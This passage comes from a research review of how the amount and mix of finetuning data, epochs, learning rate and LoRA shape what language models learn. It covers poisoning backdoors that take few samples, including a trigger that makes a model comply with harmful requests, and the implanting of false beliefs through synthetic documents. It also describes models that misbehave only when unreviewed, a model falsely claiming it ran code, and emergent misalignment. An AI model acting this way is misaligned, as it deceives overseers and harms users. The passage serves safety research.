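On maths, the judge model strongly preferred answers from the model that got far more of them wrong. Preference ratings like those in the LIMA study can therefore reflect good style rather than ability. The results fit the hypothesis as it applies to format, but not its broader claim that a small dataset is enough.

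Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute persisted because the hypothesis never specified how well the model has to perform. They measure how much information a model with weights $\theta$ needs in order to reach a score $\delta$ on a task $T$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

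Here $P$ is a computer program that can use the model. Its length includes any prompt, compressed training data or new weights it contains. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a short paragraph, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that.

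A little information therefore brings a large gain, part of which probably comes from learning the expected answer format, and further gains require far more information. Zhou and colleagues mainly studied the initial gain, and Raghavendra and colleagues the later ones. The measured program lengths are upper bounds, because a shorter program may exist. There is also no agreed length below which a change counts as superficial, so the hypothesis is better treated as a matter of degree than as true or false.

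### Refusals

LIMA's training data included 13 examples of fully or partly refusing a harmful request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. With only 30 prompts, the true overall rate of safe responses could plausibly be from about 60% to 90%. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the model with one trained without the 13 examples, so it is unclear how much those examples contributed. Very small datasets can also weaken refusals that a model has already learned.

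### Abilities the model already has

Some pretrained models can do a task but rarely show it until finetuning or a good prompt brings the ability out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, measured how small an update can do this. It trained a few randomly chosen weights, left the rest fixed, and recorded how much of the gap between the pretrained and the fully finetuned model this closed:

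$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{few weights}} - \text{score}_{\text{pretrained}}}{\text{score}_{\text{full}} - \text{score}_{\text{pretrained}}}$$

Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the gap in score between the pretrained model and the fully finetuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If the pretrained model scored 20% and the fully finetuned one 60%, for example, recovering half the gap would mean scoring 40%. The share of the gap recovered rose with the number of weights trained, following an S-shaped logistic curve across several tasks, model families and model sizes.

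This experiment varied the number of trainable weights, so it doesn't show that a few examples are enough. It does limit how much finetuning can have added, because 100 weights at 16 bits each can store at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. An update that small can make a model more likely to use a method it already has for solving maths problems, but it can't contain the method itself.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a measure that applies to ordinary training data. They add up the model's loss on each of $n$ training examples just before it learns from that example, then subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

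$$EDL = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Excess description length (EDL) is the amount of useful information, in bits, that a model has absorbed from the data. Suppose two models start with a loss of 4 bits per example and finish at 0.5. The first model's loss is 4 on the first example, 1 on the second and 0.5 on the next eight, so its EDL is 4 bits. The second model's loss falls evenly over 1,000 examples, so its EDL is about 1,750 bits. The first model probably had the ability already, and the second had to learn it.

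*Bits That Count*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, applied this measure to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Drawing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and in many cases a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large share of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to what the model already knew about the task. Donoway and colleagues caution that learning an answer format also produces rapid early progress, so a quick gain alone doesn't prove that the model already had the ability.

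### New facts

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, compared finetuning Gemini 1.5 Pro to adopt a tone with finetuning it to learn new facts. For each of ten tones, they finetuned the model on 500 to 700 short conversations. Another model then matched ten answers to the ten tones with 96.3% accuracy, where random matching would average 10%. They also finetuned Gemini on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its pretraining data ended, but it answered only 11% of questions about them correctly. Both experiments ran for 40 epochs.

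That contrast mixes several differences. A tone amounts to a few bits of information, while the articles contained hundreds of facts, many of them numbers. The tone models also trained and took their test in the same conversational format, whereas the other models trained on articles and then had to answer questions. Zhao and colleagues separated these factors by finetuning nearly 700 more models on sets of 20, 200 or 4,000 facts, with about 10,000 characters of text per fact:

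- Accuracy fell as the number of facts grew, even though the amount of data and the number of epochs grew too.
- Questions with answers worked better than articles as training data, even when the test was to fill a gap in an article.
- Numbers were harder to learn than categories or emotions.
- Facts about a real person or place were not significantly harder to learn than facts about a character the model was supposed to play.

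Zhao and colleagues conclude that there is no fundamental divide between style and knowledge. The last result is good evidence for this, because it compares a persona with outside facts while holding the amount of information fixed. The models could recall what they had learned when asked directly, but they still struggled to use it in multi-step reasoning.

Replacing an existing belief takes more data. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on model-written documents that resemble pretraining text. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct was trained on one false fact at a time, each with a detailed backstory. One such fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A full run used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

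They tested belief in three ways. First, they checked whether the model used the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Second, they challenged the model, for example by telling it that its recent training had included something false, or by having another model argue with it over four turns. Third, they checked whether the model represented the fact as true, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations.

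When tested, models kept treating most of the implanted facts as true, apart from the most absurd ones. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but called it false when asked to find errors in a text about it. In a stricter test on a smaller model, probes could still tell most of the implanted facts from genuine knowledge, failing only on the most plausible ones.

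Slocum and colleagues finetuned models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents asserting false claims. Belief in the claims typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, models mostly gave the false answer to direct questions about the more plausible claims. Adding more documents continued to strengthen belief in absurd claims and improve results on harder tests.

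Training worked a lot better when the documents were consistent with the backstory and restated its claims directly, but citing well-known people and institutions for credibility made no difference. Using more varied documents hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions but made it much more likely to apply the fact elsewhere. For the same number of training steps, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using new ones for plausible facts, but less well for absurd ones.

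Documents worked well for Slocum and colleagues but poorly for Zhao and colleagues, probably in large part because of the amount of text. Slocum and colleagues used 1 to 5 million tokens for one fact, at least about 400 times the 10,000 characters (about 2,500 tokens) that Zhao and colleagues used. However, the fact in Slocum and colleagues' work included a whole backstory, so the two counts are not strictly comparable.

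Implanted facts may also affect behaviour less than these tests suggest. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, also from ICML 2026, trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' attitudes changed on directly related questions but not in later tasks, whereas training on political conversations did affect a later task. Slocum and colleagues mostly chose tasks that called for the implanted fact itself, which is an easier test than whether a fact changes a model's attitudes. (Documents can also teach values directly, as a later section describes.)

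Narrow finetuning can also leave unwanted traces in a model's activations, even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers used these traces to identify the subject of the finetuning data. Mixing in other data greatly reduced the traces but sometimes made the model learn the intended content less well.

### Does "drawing out" or "teaching" predict the dose?

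The distinction is circular if the only evidence that an ability was latent is that the model learned it quickly. EDL doesn't solve this problem, because calculating it requires the finished model's loss. The starting score isn't enough to identify a latent ability either, because models with and without one can start from the same score, as Donoway and colleagues point out. The training method doesn't identify it either. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), good demonstrations in SFT may teach behaviour that a model would never have produced itself, and RL may only amplify behaviour the model already had.

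A fair test has to establish which behaviours the model already has before finetuning begins. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* by training five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answer. For example, one ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, and another left out obvious risks. Each had a control model without the hidden behaviour, and ten standard attempts to provoke the behaviour failed to distinguish the model from its control.

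Kane and colleagues then finetuned every model on 450 open examples of the behaviour for 100 steps, updating a random 5% of the trainable weights. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour learned to show it faster than its control. They found the same pattern in seven models built by another group, this time finetuning on 200 examples of behaviour that was only related to the hidden one.

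The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had deliberately put in. An earlier search through many prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. The search found no prompts that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's weights trainable, the model reached 64% of its fully trained score for fabricated code runs and 0% for the other two behaviours. Some behaviours may be easier to learn than others, so the comparisons between matched models are stronger evidence.

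These experiments show that whether a behaviour is latent or absent can predict which of two models will learn it faster. But the gap between the models depended on limiting how many weights could change. With too few trainable weights neither model learned, and with too many both did. In ordinary finetuning, a latent behaviour may therefore not need noticeably fewer examples than an equally simple absent one.

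For facts, Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the model gave to the false answers before finetuning explained about 60% of the variation in how well 24 facts took hold at a fixed dose. Asking the model to rate each fact's plausibility predicted this less well. This suggests that a fact can be "already there" in the model to a greater or lesser degree.

The two-outcome model from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much the starting point matters. A behaviour that starts at 2% needs 4.9 units of training to reach 50%, while one that starts at 0.02%, a hundred times rarer, needs about 9.5, roughly twice as much. So rarity alone probably doesn't explain why teaching a tone takes 100 short examples and teaching a false belief takes thousands of documents. The amount of information to be learned, the strength of any conflicting belief and the difficulty of the test probably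 account for much of the remaining difference. No study here combines these factors into a formula that predicts how many examples are needed.

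## Does the number of examples matter, or their share of the data?

Adding ordinary data to a finetuning set lowers the share of examples that show a given behaviour but leaves their number unchanged. This weakens the behaviour mainly when the added examples train the model against it.

### Behaviours tied to a trigger

The clearest evidence that the number of examples can matter more than their share of the data comes from research on backdoors, which are behaviours a model shows only when its input contains a particular cue, called a trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through the ordinary text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They then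 measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output, which is how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably garbled text.

With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the models didn't learn the behaviour. The 250 documents supplied 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so a roughly 20-fold difference in share had little effect on the result. The larger models were trained on more clean data, and if larger models need fewer examples to learn a behaviour, that could have hidden some of the effect of dilution. But Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the outcome was similar.

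In finetuning, too, the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many planted examples were needed to teach this behaviour. They also finetuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German at the trigger. The success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 planted examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

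For Llama they fitted the formula

$$R = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{m}}$$

where $R$ is the rate of the behaviour when the trigger is present, $m$ is the number of planted examples and $n$ is the total number of examples. By this formula, an 80% rate takes about 30 planted examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The number needed grows roughly as $\log \log n$, which is extremely slow. An automated search picked the formula from many candidates, and Souly and colleagues caution that slightly different data could have led to another one. The weak dependence on $n$ is more trustworthy than the exact expression.

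### Examples, steps and learning rate

The number of planted examples is also an imperfect measure of the dose. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and taught it to switch languages in response to a trigger. They varied how often a batch contained planted examples and what share of those batches the examples made up. Putting planted examples in every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch made little difference to the number needed. The model needed more planted examples when they made up a larger share of each batch that contained them.

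Souly and colleagues hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on the behaviour. Each batch of 1,024 examples contained about 100 planted ones at 10% density and about 500 at 50%, but produced only one step in both cases. The model needed slightly fewer steps when the batches were denser, so the effect seems to depend on both the number of steps and the number of planted examples. The researchers expect the step requirement to matter only when a batch contains many planted examples.

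A higher learning rate can partly make up for having fewer planted examples. The GPT-3.5 Turbo runs used batches of one, so each planted example produced one training step. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of planted examples needed from 90 to 20 in a dataset of 1,000. If only the sum of learning rates over the planted examples mattered, about 6 would have been enough.

The position of the planted examples also matters. In the Llama runs, they worked best when spread evenly through the data. Twenty could be enough at the start of finetuning but not at the end, after the model had trained on thousands of ordinary examples. The model needed fewer planted examples at the end if it had trained on fewer ordinary ones first. Ordinary examples therefore made the behaviour harder to learn in these runs, and Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. In the Pythia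 experiments, by contrast, checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into pretraining, trained at the same learning rate, all learned the behaviour within four batches of planted examples.

The learning-rate schedule makes it harder to compare the effects of planting examples at different points in finetuning. When the rate declined steadily, planted examples at the end had little effect because the training steps were small by then. But later clean training can erase what the model learned from examples at the start (see the section on later training).

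### Why clean data may not dilute a triggered behaviour

The two-outcome model from the section on curves helps to explain these results. Suppose a dataset has $N$ planted examples with the trigger and $M$ clean examples without it. Let $p_T$ be the rate of the behaviour on prompts with the trigger and $p_C$ the rate on clean prompts. To first order, one pass over the data changes the log-odds of the behaviour on triggered prompts in proportion to

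$$N K_{TT}(1-p_T) - M K_{TC}\,p_C$$

Here $K_{TT}$ measures how strongly training on one triggered prompt affects another, and $K_{TC}$ measures how strongly training on a clean prompt affects a triggered one. The clean examples counteract the effect of the triggered ones only in proportion to $p_C$. A model that answers English questions in English already does what the clean examples teach, so $p_C$ is close to zero, and the second term stays small even when $M$ is very large.

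If the model starts to show the behaviour on clean prompts, $p_C$ rises and training on the clean examples begins to lower it again. The planted examples' share of the data should therefore affect how well the model confines the behaviour to the trigger. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 finetuning runs that varied the number of planted examples and their ratio to clean ones. The number determined whether a model learned a triggered behaviour, and the ratio largely determined whether the behaviour stayed tied to the trigger.

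The Llama experiment is good evidence that unrelated data doesn't dilute a triggered behaviour, but it provides little evidence about closely contrasting data. For every planted example, Souly and colleagues included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. These refusals are the examples most directly opposed to the planted ones, and the ratio between the two never changed. Only the ordinary, harmless instruction data grew, by a factor of a hundred.

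### Behaviours without a trigger

When good and bad examples answer the same kind of prompt, the model has no cue to separate them. In the calculation above, $p_T$ and $p_C$ become a single rate $p$, all the interactions have the same strength $K$, and the change in log-odds is proportional to

$$K\,[\,N(1-p) - Mp\,]$$

This is zero when $p = N/(N+M)$, which is the share of examples that show the behaviour. In this simple model, that share determines how often the language model would eventually show the behaviour. The number of steps and the learning rate determine how close it gets to that rate.

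Kaplan's medical experiment, which replaced a growing share of the correct answers with harmful ones, comes close to these conditions. The table shows how Qwen3.5-9B responded with reasoning off. For the last column, Kaplan measured the model's activations along a direction associated with power-seeking.

| Harmful share | Harmful examples | Harmful answers to new medical questions | Internal shift, as % of its maximum |
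|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,500 | 8% | 20% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 25% | 49% |
| 75% | 4,500 | 42% | 71% |
| 90% | 5,400 | 51% | 94% |
| 100% | 6,000 | 54% | 100% |

The rate of harmful answers rose with the share but stayed well below it. Part of the gap comes from the classifier, which recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful. Correcting for that raises the last figure to about 70%, still below the 100% at which the simple model would settle. The internal measure followed the share more closely, but it isn't specific to harm, since finetuning on correct answers alone had moved it about twice as far as the harmful content later did. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, also changed with the share. On Kaplan's resource questions, it gave the aligned answer 19 percentage points less often at a 75% share and 31 points less often at 100%.

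A little reasoning hid much of this effect in Qwen. In a separate run at a 75% share, the shift on the resource questions was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points when Qwen first reasoned for up to 256 tokens. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler text also seemed to hide some of the shift, though that result is less certain.

Kaplan's design can't separate the effect of number from that of share, because every increase in the harmful share also added harmful examples and removed correct ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) changed the number of bad examples while keeping their share at 100%. After they finetuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, about 45% of its answers to 44 broader questions were misaligned. A single pass over a random 1% of these examples was not enough to produce this effect,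 but a random 5%, or 295 examples, produced a slightly higher rate than the full set. Using twenty times as many examples therefore didn't increase misalignment.

Kaplan's 25% mixture had about five times as many harmful examples as that 5% subset, but it also had 4,500 correct ones, and it produced no reliably detectable shift on his resource questions. The contrast suggests that competing examples matter a lot, though the comparison isn't clean because the two studies used different models, learning rates, advice and test questions. OpenAI's mixtures of correct and incorrect data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), described in a later section, also suggest that share matters.

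Some kinds of harmless data do less than others to preserve a model's refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied examples that weaken refusals despite having no harmful content. A larger share of these examples weakened refusals more, but mixing in ordinary instruction data only partly offset the damage. This is probably because ordinary helpful answers dilute these examples but don't teach a model to refuse.

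### How mixing can create a trigger

Adding good data can also turn a general behaviour into a triggered one. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On ordinary questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for the answer inside a Python code template, the rates were much higher:

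| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, with code template | GPT-4.1, with code template |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

When prompts used the template, average misalignment depended only weakly on the examples' share of the data, especially in GPT-4o. The chat examples mostly suppressed misalignment on prompts that resembled chat. On some questions, though, misalignment with the template peaked at an intermediate share and then fell.

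A 10% share of harmless chat nearly removed misalignment on ordinary questions here, whereas a 25% share of correct medical answers still left a 30-point shift in Kaplan's tests with reasoning off. This is probably because code prompts look different from chat prompts, so a model can learn a different behaviour for each. Kaplan's correct and harmful answers were to the same kind of question, so the prompts gave the model no such cue.

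The same thing can happen when the good and bad examples look very similar. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Tests that use only ordinary prompts can therefore overstate how well dilution works.

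### Which examples are in the set

Two datasets can have the same number and share of bad examples and still produce very different models. Paulo and colleagues estimated how much each piece of bad advice contributed to misalignment, using a method called influence functions. For a measure $\phi$ of misaligned behaviour and the loss $\ell_m$ on example $m$, the estimated effect of giving that example slightly more weight is

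$$-\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_m$$

The two gradients measure how changes to the weights affect misalignment and the loss on the example. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, corrects for the loss being more sensitive to some weight changes than to others. A version that needs less compute leaves out $H$ and compares only the directions of the gradients, and it worked almost as well.

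Paulo and colleagues then checked the estimates by retraining the model 12 times on each filtered dataset. Training on one selected 5% of the bad data led to misalignment rates of up to 60%, while another 5% led to only 20%. Removing the most influential fifth of the career advice lowered the rate from 45% to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Repeating examples to keep the number of gradient steps equal hardly changed these filtering results, so the amount of training doesn't explain them. Part of the difference seems to come from how well each set teaches the bad advice itself. Training on the least influential fifth lowered the rate of bad advice within the training topic from about 95% to just under 80%.

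Paulo and colleagues sorted the data by estimated influence and trained on one tenth at a time. Misalignment generally rose with estimated influence across the whole range, so the differences don't come from a few extreme examples. The most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential gave one about 20 points below.

The influential examples are hard to recognise by reading them. They tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples for those qualities worked less well than using the influence estimates. Their influence also depended on the model. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice.

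The choice of examples also matters when the data looks harmless. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) describe a 2024 experiment in which He and colleagues finetuned a model on 100 harmless examples. Harmful requests succeeded over 70% of the time when the examples were chosen for their gradients, compared with 13% when they were chosen at random. Reddy and colleagues used a related method to remove a fifth of Tulu 3, a finetuning dataset of 939,343 examples. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack on their safeguards.

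### Choosing a predictor

When a triggered behaviour is mixed into a large amount of unrelated data, the number of examples of it is the best simple predictor, with adjustments for learning rate and batch density. Their share of the data is probably a better predictor when there are at least a few hundred examples of the behaviour and other examples give opposite answers to the same kind of prompt. Even when the number and share are the same, the choice of examples can make a difference of 40 points, but measuring this effect requires access to the model's gradients.

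For broad misalignment without a trigger, nobody appears to have varied the number of harmful examples and the number of directly competing correct ones independently. Such a comparison could strengthen the case that share matters. For example, researchers could finetune a model on 300, 1,500 or 6,000 harmful medical answers, combining each set with no correct answers, an equal number or four times as many. Repeating the runs with different random draws of examples would average out differences between individual examples. Adding correct answers also adds gradient steps, so control runs would need to add the same amount of unrelated text instead. If the correct answers reduced misalignment much more than the unrelated text did, competition between examples would be the likely cause.

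## Do more epochs, a higher learning rate or a different training method act like more data?

Repeating examples can substitute for new ones until the model has memorised them, and a higher learning rate can substitute for extra gradient steps as long as each step stays small. Neither adds information beyond what is in the dataset. LoRA learns about as well as full finetuning unless the dataset is too large for the adapter. In reinforcement learning, the effective amount of training depends on the variety of tasks as well as the number of steps.

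### Repeating examples

Adding epochs usually adds gradient steps too, so a fair test of repetition has to hold the number of steps fixed. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They finetuned three base models on long chains of thought, which are step-by-step reasoning written out before an answer. The examples covered maths, coding and general prompts, with up to 10,000 tokens each. In the main comparison, every run took 51,200 steps with a batch size of one. The table gives average accuracy on two years of AIME, a maths competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

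| Distinct examples | Epochs | Olmo3-7B accuracy | Training tokens Olmo3-7B predicts correctly | Qwen3-4B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2% | 75.7% | 8.4% |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6% | 84.1% | 21.8% |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5% | 92.2% | 29.1% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5% | 98.0% | 25.7% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8% | 100% | 22.9% |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4% | 100% | 12.4% |

Replacing new examples with repeats more than doubled Olmo's accuracy. The gain levelled off once the model could predict nearly every training token. The formulas in the section on curves would predict this, since the training signal fades as the model's output approaches the data. The smaller Qwen model memorised its data sooner, and its accuracy then fell by more than half as the number of distinct examples shrank.

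Most of the gain seems to have come from learning to finish answers. Answers were limited to 30,000 tokens, and the one-epoch models often reached that limit without giving a final answer. On GPQA, Olmo finished 31% of its answers after one epoch and got 13% of all answers right. After 16 epochs on 3,200 examples, it finished 99% and got 40% right. Accuracy among finished answers was similar, at 43% after one epoch and 41% after 16. The one-epoch model may have finished mainly the easier questions, which would hide some improvement in reasoning.

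Training on solutions that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as training on correct ones. In runs of 6,400 steps with 16 epochs, Olmo scored 29.3% on GPQA after training on wrong solutions and 23.4% after training on correct ones. On AIME 2025, it scored 33.3% with wrong solutions and 34.2% with correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions may help because they come from harder problems. Another possibility is that the model mainly learned how to set out and end a long piece of reasoning, which it can learn from wrong solutions too.

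New examples still helped when they contained something worth learning. With the number of epochs fixed at 16, going from 400 to 1,600 examples raised Olmo's average accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5% when an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, but only from 20.6% to 20.8% when a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote them.

Each configuration had a single random seed, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The learning rate is unlikely to explain the large differences, because Kopiczko and colleagues chose it for the run with one epoch on 51,200 examples, a choice that should have favoured new data over repetition.

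Loss on held-out examples rose along with accuracy. Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, saw an early case of this when they finetuned a model on multiple-choice science questions. Training loss dropped abruptly at the end of each epoch, from 0.8 to 0.5 and then from 0.5 to below 0.2, which suggested that the model had memorised questions after seeing them once. In a later run, held-out loss got worse in the third epoch while accuracy on new questions kept improving. The likely cause is overconfidence, as in the runs of O'Neill and colleagues. If the probability of the right answer falls from 10% to 1%, the loss on that question doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, but it still counts as only one wrong answer.

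The advantage of repetition in long reasoning may not carry over to other kinds of finetuning. Kopiczko and colleagues tested only reasoning and general knowledge, and Slocum and colleagues found that repeating documents worked as well as adding new ones for teaching plausible false facts, but not absurd ones. A model trained 128 times on the same 400 refusals might refuse those requests perfectly but fail to refuse a kind of harmful request that appears only in a set of 51,200 different examples.

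### Raising the learning rate

Early in training, doubling the learning rate $\eta$ roughly doubles the change in the model's scores, $\Delta z = \eta K(q - \pi)$, because the gap between the data and the model's output, $q - \pi$, has barely changed yet. Doubling the data in a one-epoch run has a similar early effect because it doubles the number of steps. The two effects diverge because training recalculates the gap after every step. If one step of plain gradient descent removes a fraction $a$ of the remaining error along some direction in the weights, two steps leave $(1-a)^2$ of the error, while a single step of twice the size leaves $1-2a$.

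| Share of error removed by one step | Left after two steps | Left after one double-sized step |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.25% | 90% |
| 30% | 49% | 40% |
| 80% | 4% | −60% |

The negative figure means that the large step overshot the target. If the original step would already have overshot, doubling it leaves the model further from the target than it started. A model has many such directions, and a rate that suits most of them can be too high for a few. Adam's steps don't shrink in proportion to the remaining error, so Adam can overshoot at a high rate even when little error is left.

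Doubling the data gives the model more information about the task and helps average out the quirks of individual examples. A higher learning rate makes the model fit those quirks more closely. In Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, a higher rate only partly made up for having fewer planted examples.

The learning rate that gives the best results on the finetuning task may not be the one that does the least damage to the model's other abilities. Thinking Machines tested a range of learning rates and found that loss in supervised finetuning and reward in RL were both best at intermediate rates, but they didn't measure damage to other abilities. Kopiczko and colleagues likewise chose their rates by benchmark accuracy.

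A learning-rate sweep for alignment training should measure both the target behaviour and the side effects, and compare rates at the same level of the target behaviour. For example, researchers could train at each rate until the model refuses 90% of harmful requests, then record how many harmless requests it refuses and how much its general knowledge has declined. Comparing the rates after the same number of steps would be misleading, because the higher rate would usually have changed the model more.

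### When LoRA runs out of room

A LoRA adapter of rank $r$ trains $r(d_{in} + d_{out})$ numbers for a weight matrix with $d_{in}$ inputs and $d_{out}$ outputs. The open model Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. Each layer has attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately.

| Matrices in one layer | Size of each | Numbers trained at rank 1 |
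|---|---|---|
| Two attention matrices (query and output) | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Two attention matrices (key and value) | 4,096 × 1,024 | 10,240 |
| Three feed-forward matrices | 4,096 × 14,336 | 55,296 |
| Total | | 81,920 |

Over 32 layers this comes to 2.62 million parameters. The final matrix, which turns the model's internal state into scores for 128,256 tokens, adds 132,352, for a total of 2.75 million. This agrees with Thinking Machines' rounded figures of 3 million at rank 1 and 0.70 billion at rank 256. Even the larger adapter has about 9% as many parameters as the model.

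To estimate how much data fits, Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which neural networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. It also notes that language models typically have a loss of about 1 bit per token, so memorising a dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. At those rates, an adapter for this model could memorise roughly 5.5 million tokens for each unit of rank:

- A thousand examples of 500 tokens each, or 0.5 million tokens, would fit at rank 1.
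- The 40,000 documents that Slocum and colleagues used for one false fact, about 20 million tokens, would need rank 4.
- Twenty billion tokens would need a rank of about 3,600, at which point LoRA would save nothing.

These are rough upper estimates, since a model can learn a general rule from a dataset without memorising all of it, but they help explain why earlier comparisons favoured full finetuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full finetuning on about 100,000 prompts with responses and on about 20 billion tokens of text. The larger dataset far exceeds what an ordinary adapter could hold.

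Thinking Machines tested adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on two large finetuning datasets, one for instruction following and one for reasoning. High-rank adapters learned almost exactly like full finetuning, with loss falling linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower-rank adapters followed the same line at first but then learned more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner they slowed.

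LoRA matched full finetuning only when it was applied to all the layers, especially the feed-forward matrices. An adapter on the attention matrices alone (0.25 billion parameters) did worse than one on the feed-forward matrices (0.24 billion). In a test on 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA's performance also dropped more than full finetuning's with large batches, and a higher rank didn't help.

In sweeps of 14 Llama and Qwen models, the best learning rate for LoRA was roughly ten times the best rate for full finetuning. In runs of under about 100 steps, the ratio seemed to be closer to 15. LoRA starts with one of its two matrices, $B$, at zero, so changes to the other, $A$, have almost no effect until $B$ has grown, and a short run spends much of its time in that slow phase. The overall ratio has no good explanation yet. One derivation predicts 64 for Llama-3.1-8B, far from the measured value.

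A comparison that gives both methods the same learning rate therefore gives LoRA a much smaller effective dose. This could partly explain why sharp jumps disappeared in two of Prakash and Dontabhaktuni's models when they switched to LoRA without changing the rate. Matching the loss also doesn't guarantee the same side effects (a later section covers forgetting under LoRA).

### Does training loss summarise the dose?

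The final training loss might summarise the effects of the number of epochs, the learning rate and the training method if all three act mainly by changing how well the model fits its training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by training Qwen models and Phi-4 with LoRA on narrow datasets such as insecure code and bad medical advice. In most cases, misalignment on unrelated questions rose roughly logarithmically as training loss fell, so each halving of the loss lowered the alignment score by about the same number of points. Individual runs fluctuated around this trend, and in some cases the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off.

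Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the learning-rate schedule affects how harmful a model becomes, apart from its effect on loss. They finetuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice for about 300 steps under several schedules, some of which lowered the rate smoothly while others repeatedly raised it again. They then searched for pairs of runs in which the run with lower training loss also gave less harmful answers. A large difference in harmlessness within such a pair would suggest that one schedule had taught the narrow advice with less broad harm. The table gives the largest difference they found, on a harmlessness score from 0 to 100, and the correlation between loss and that score across all the runs.

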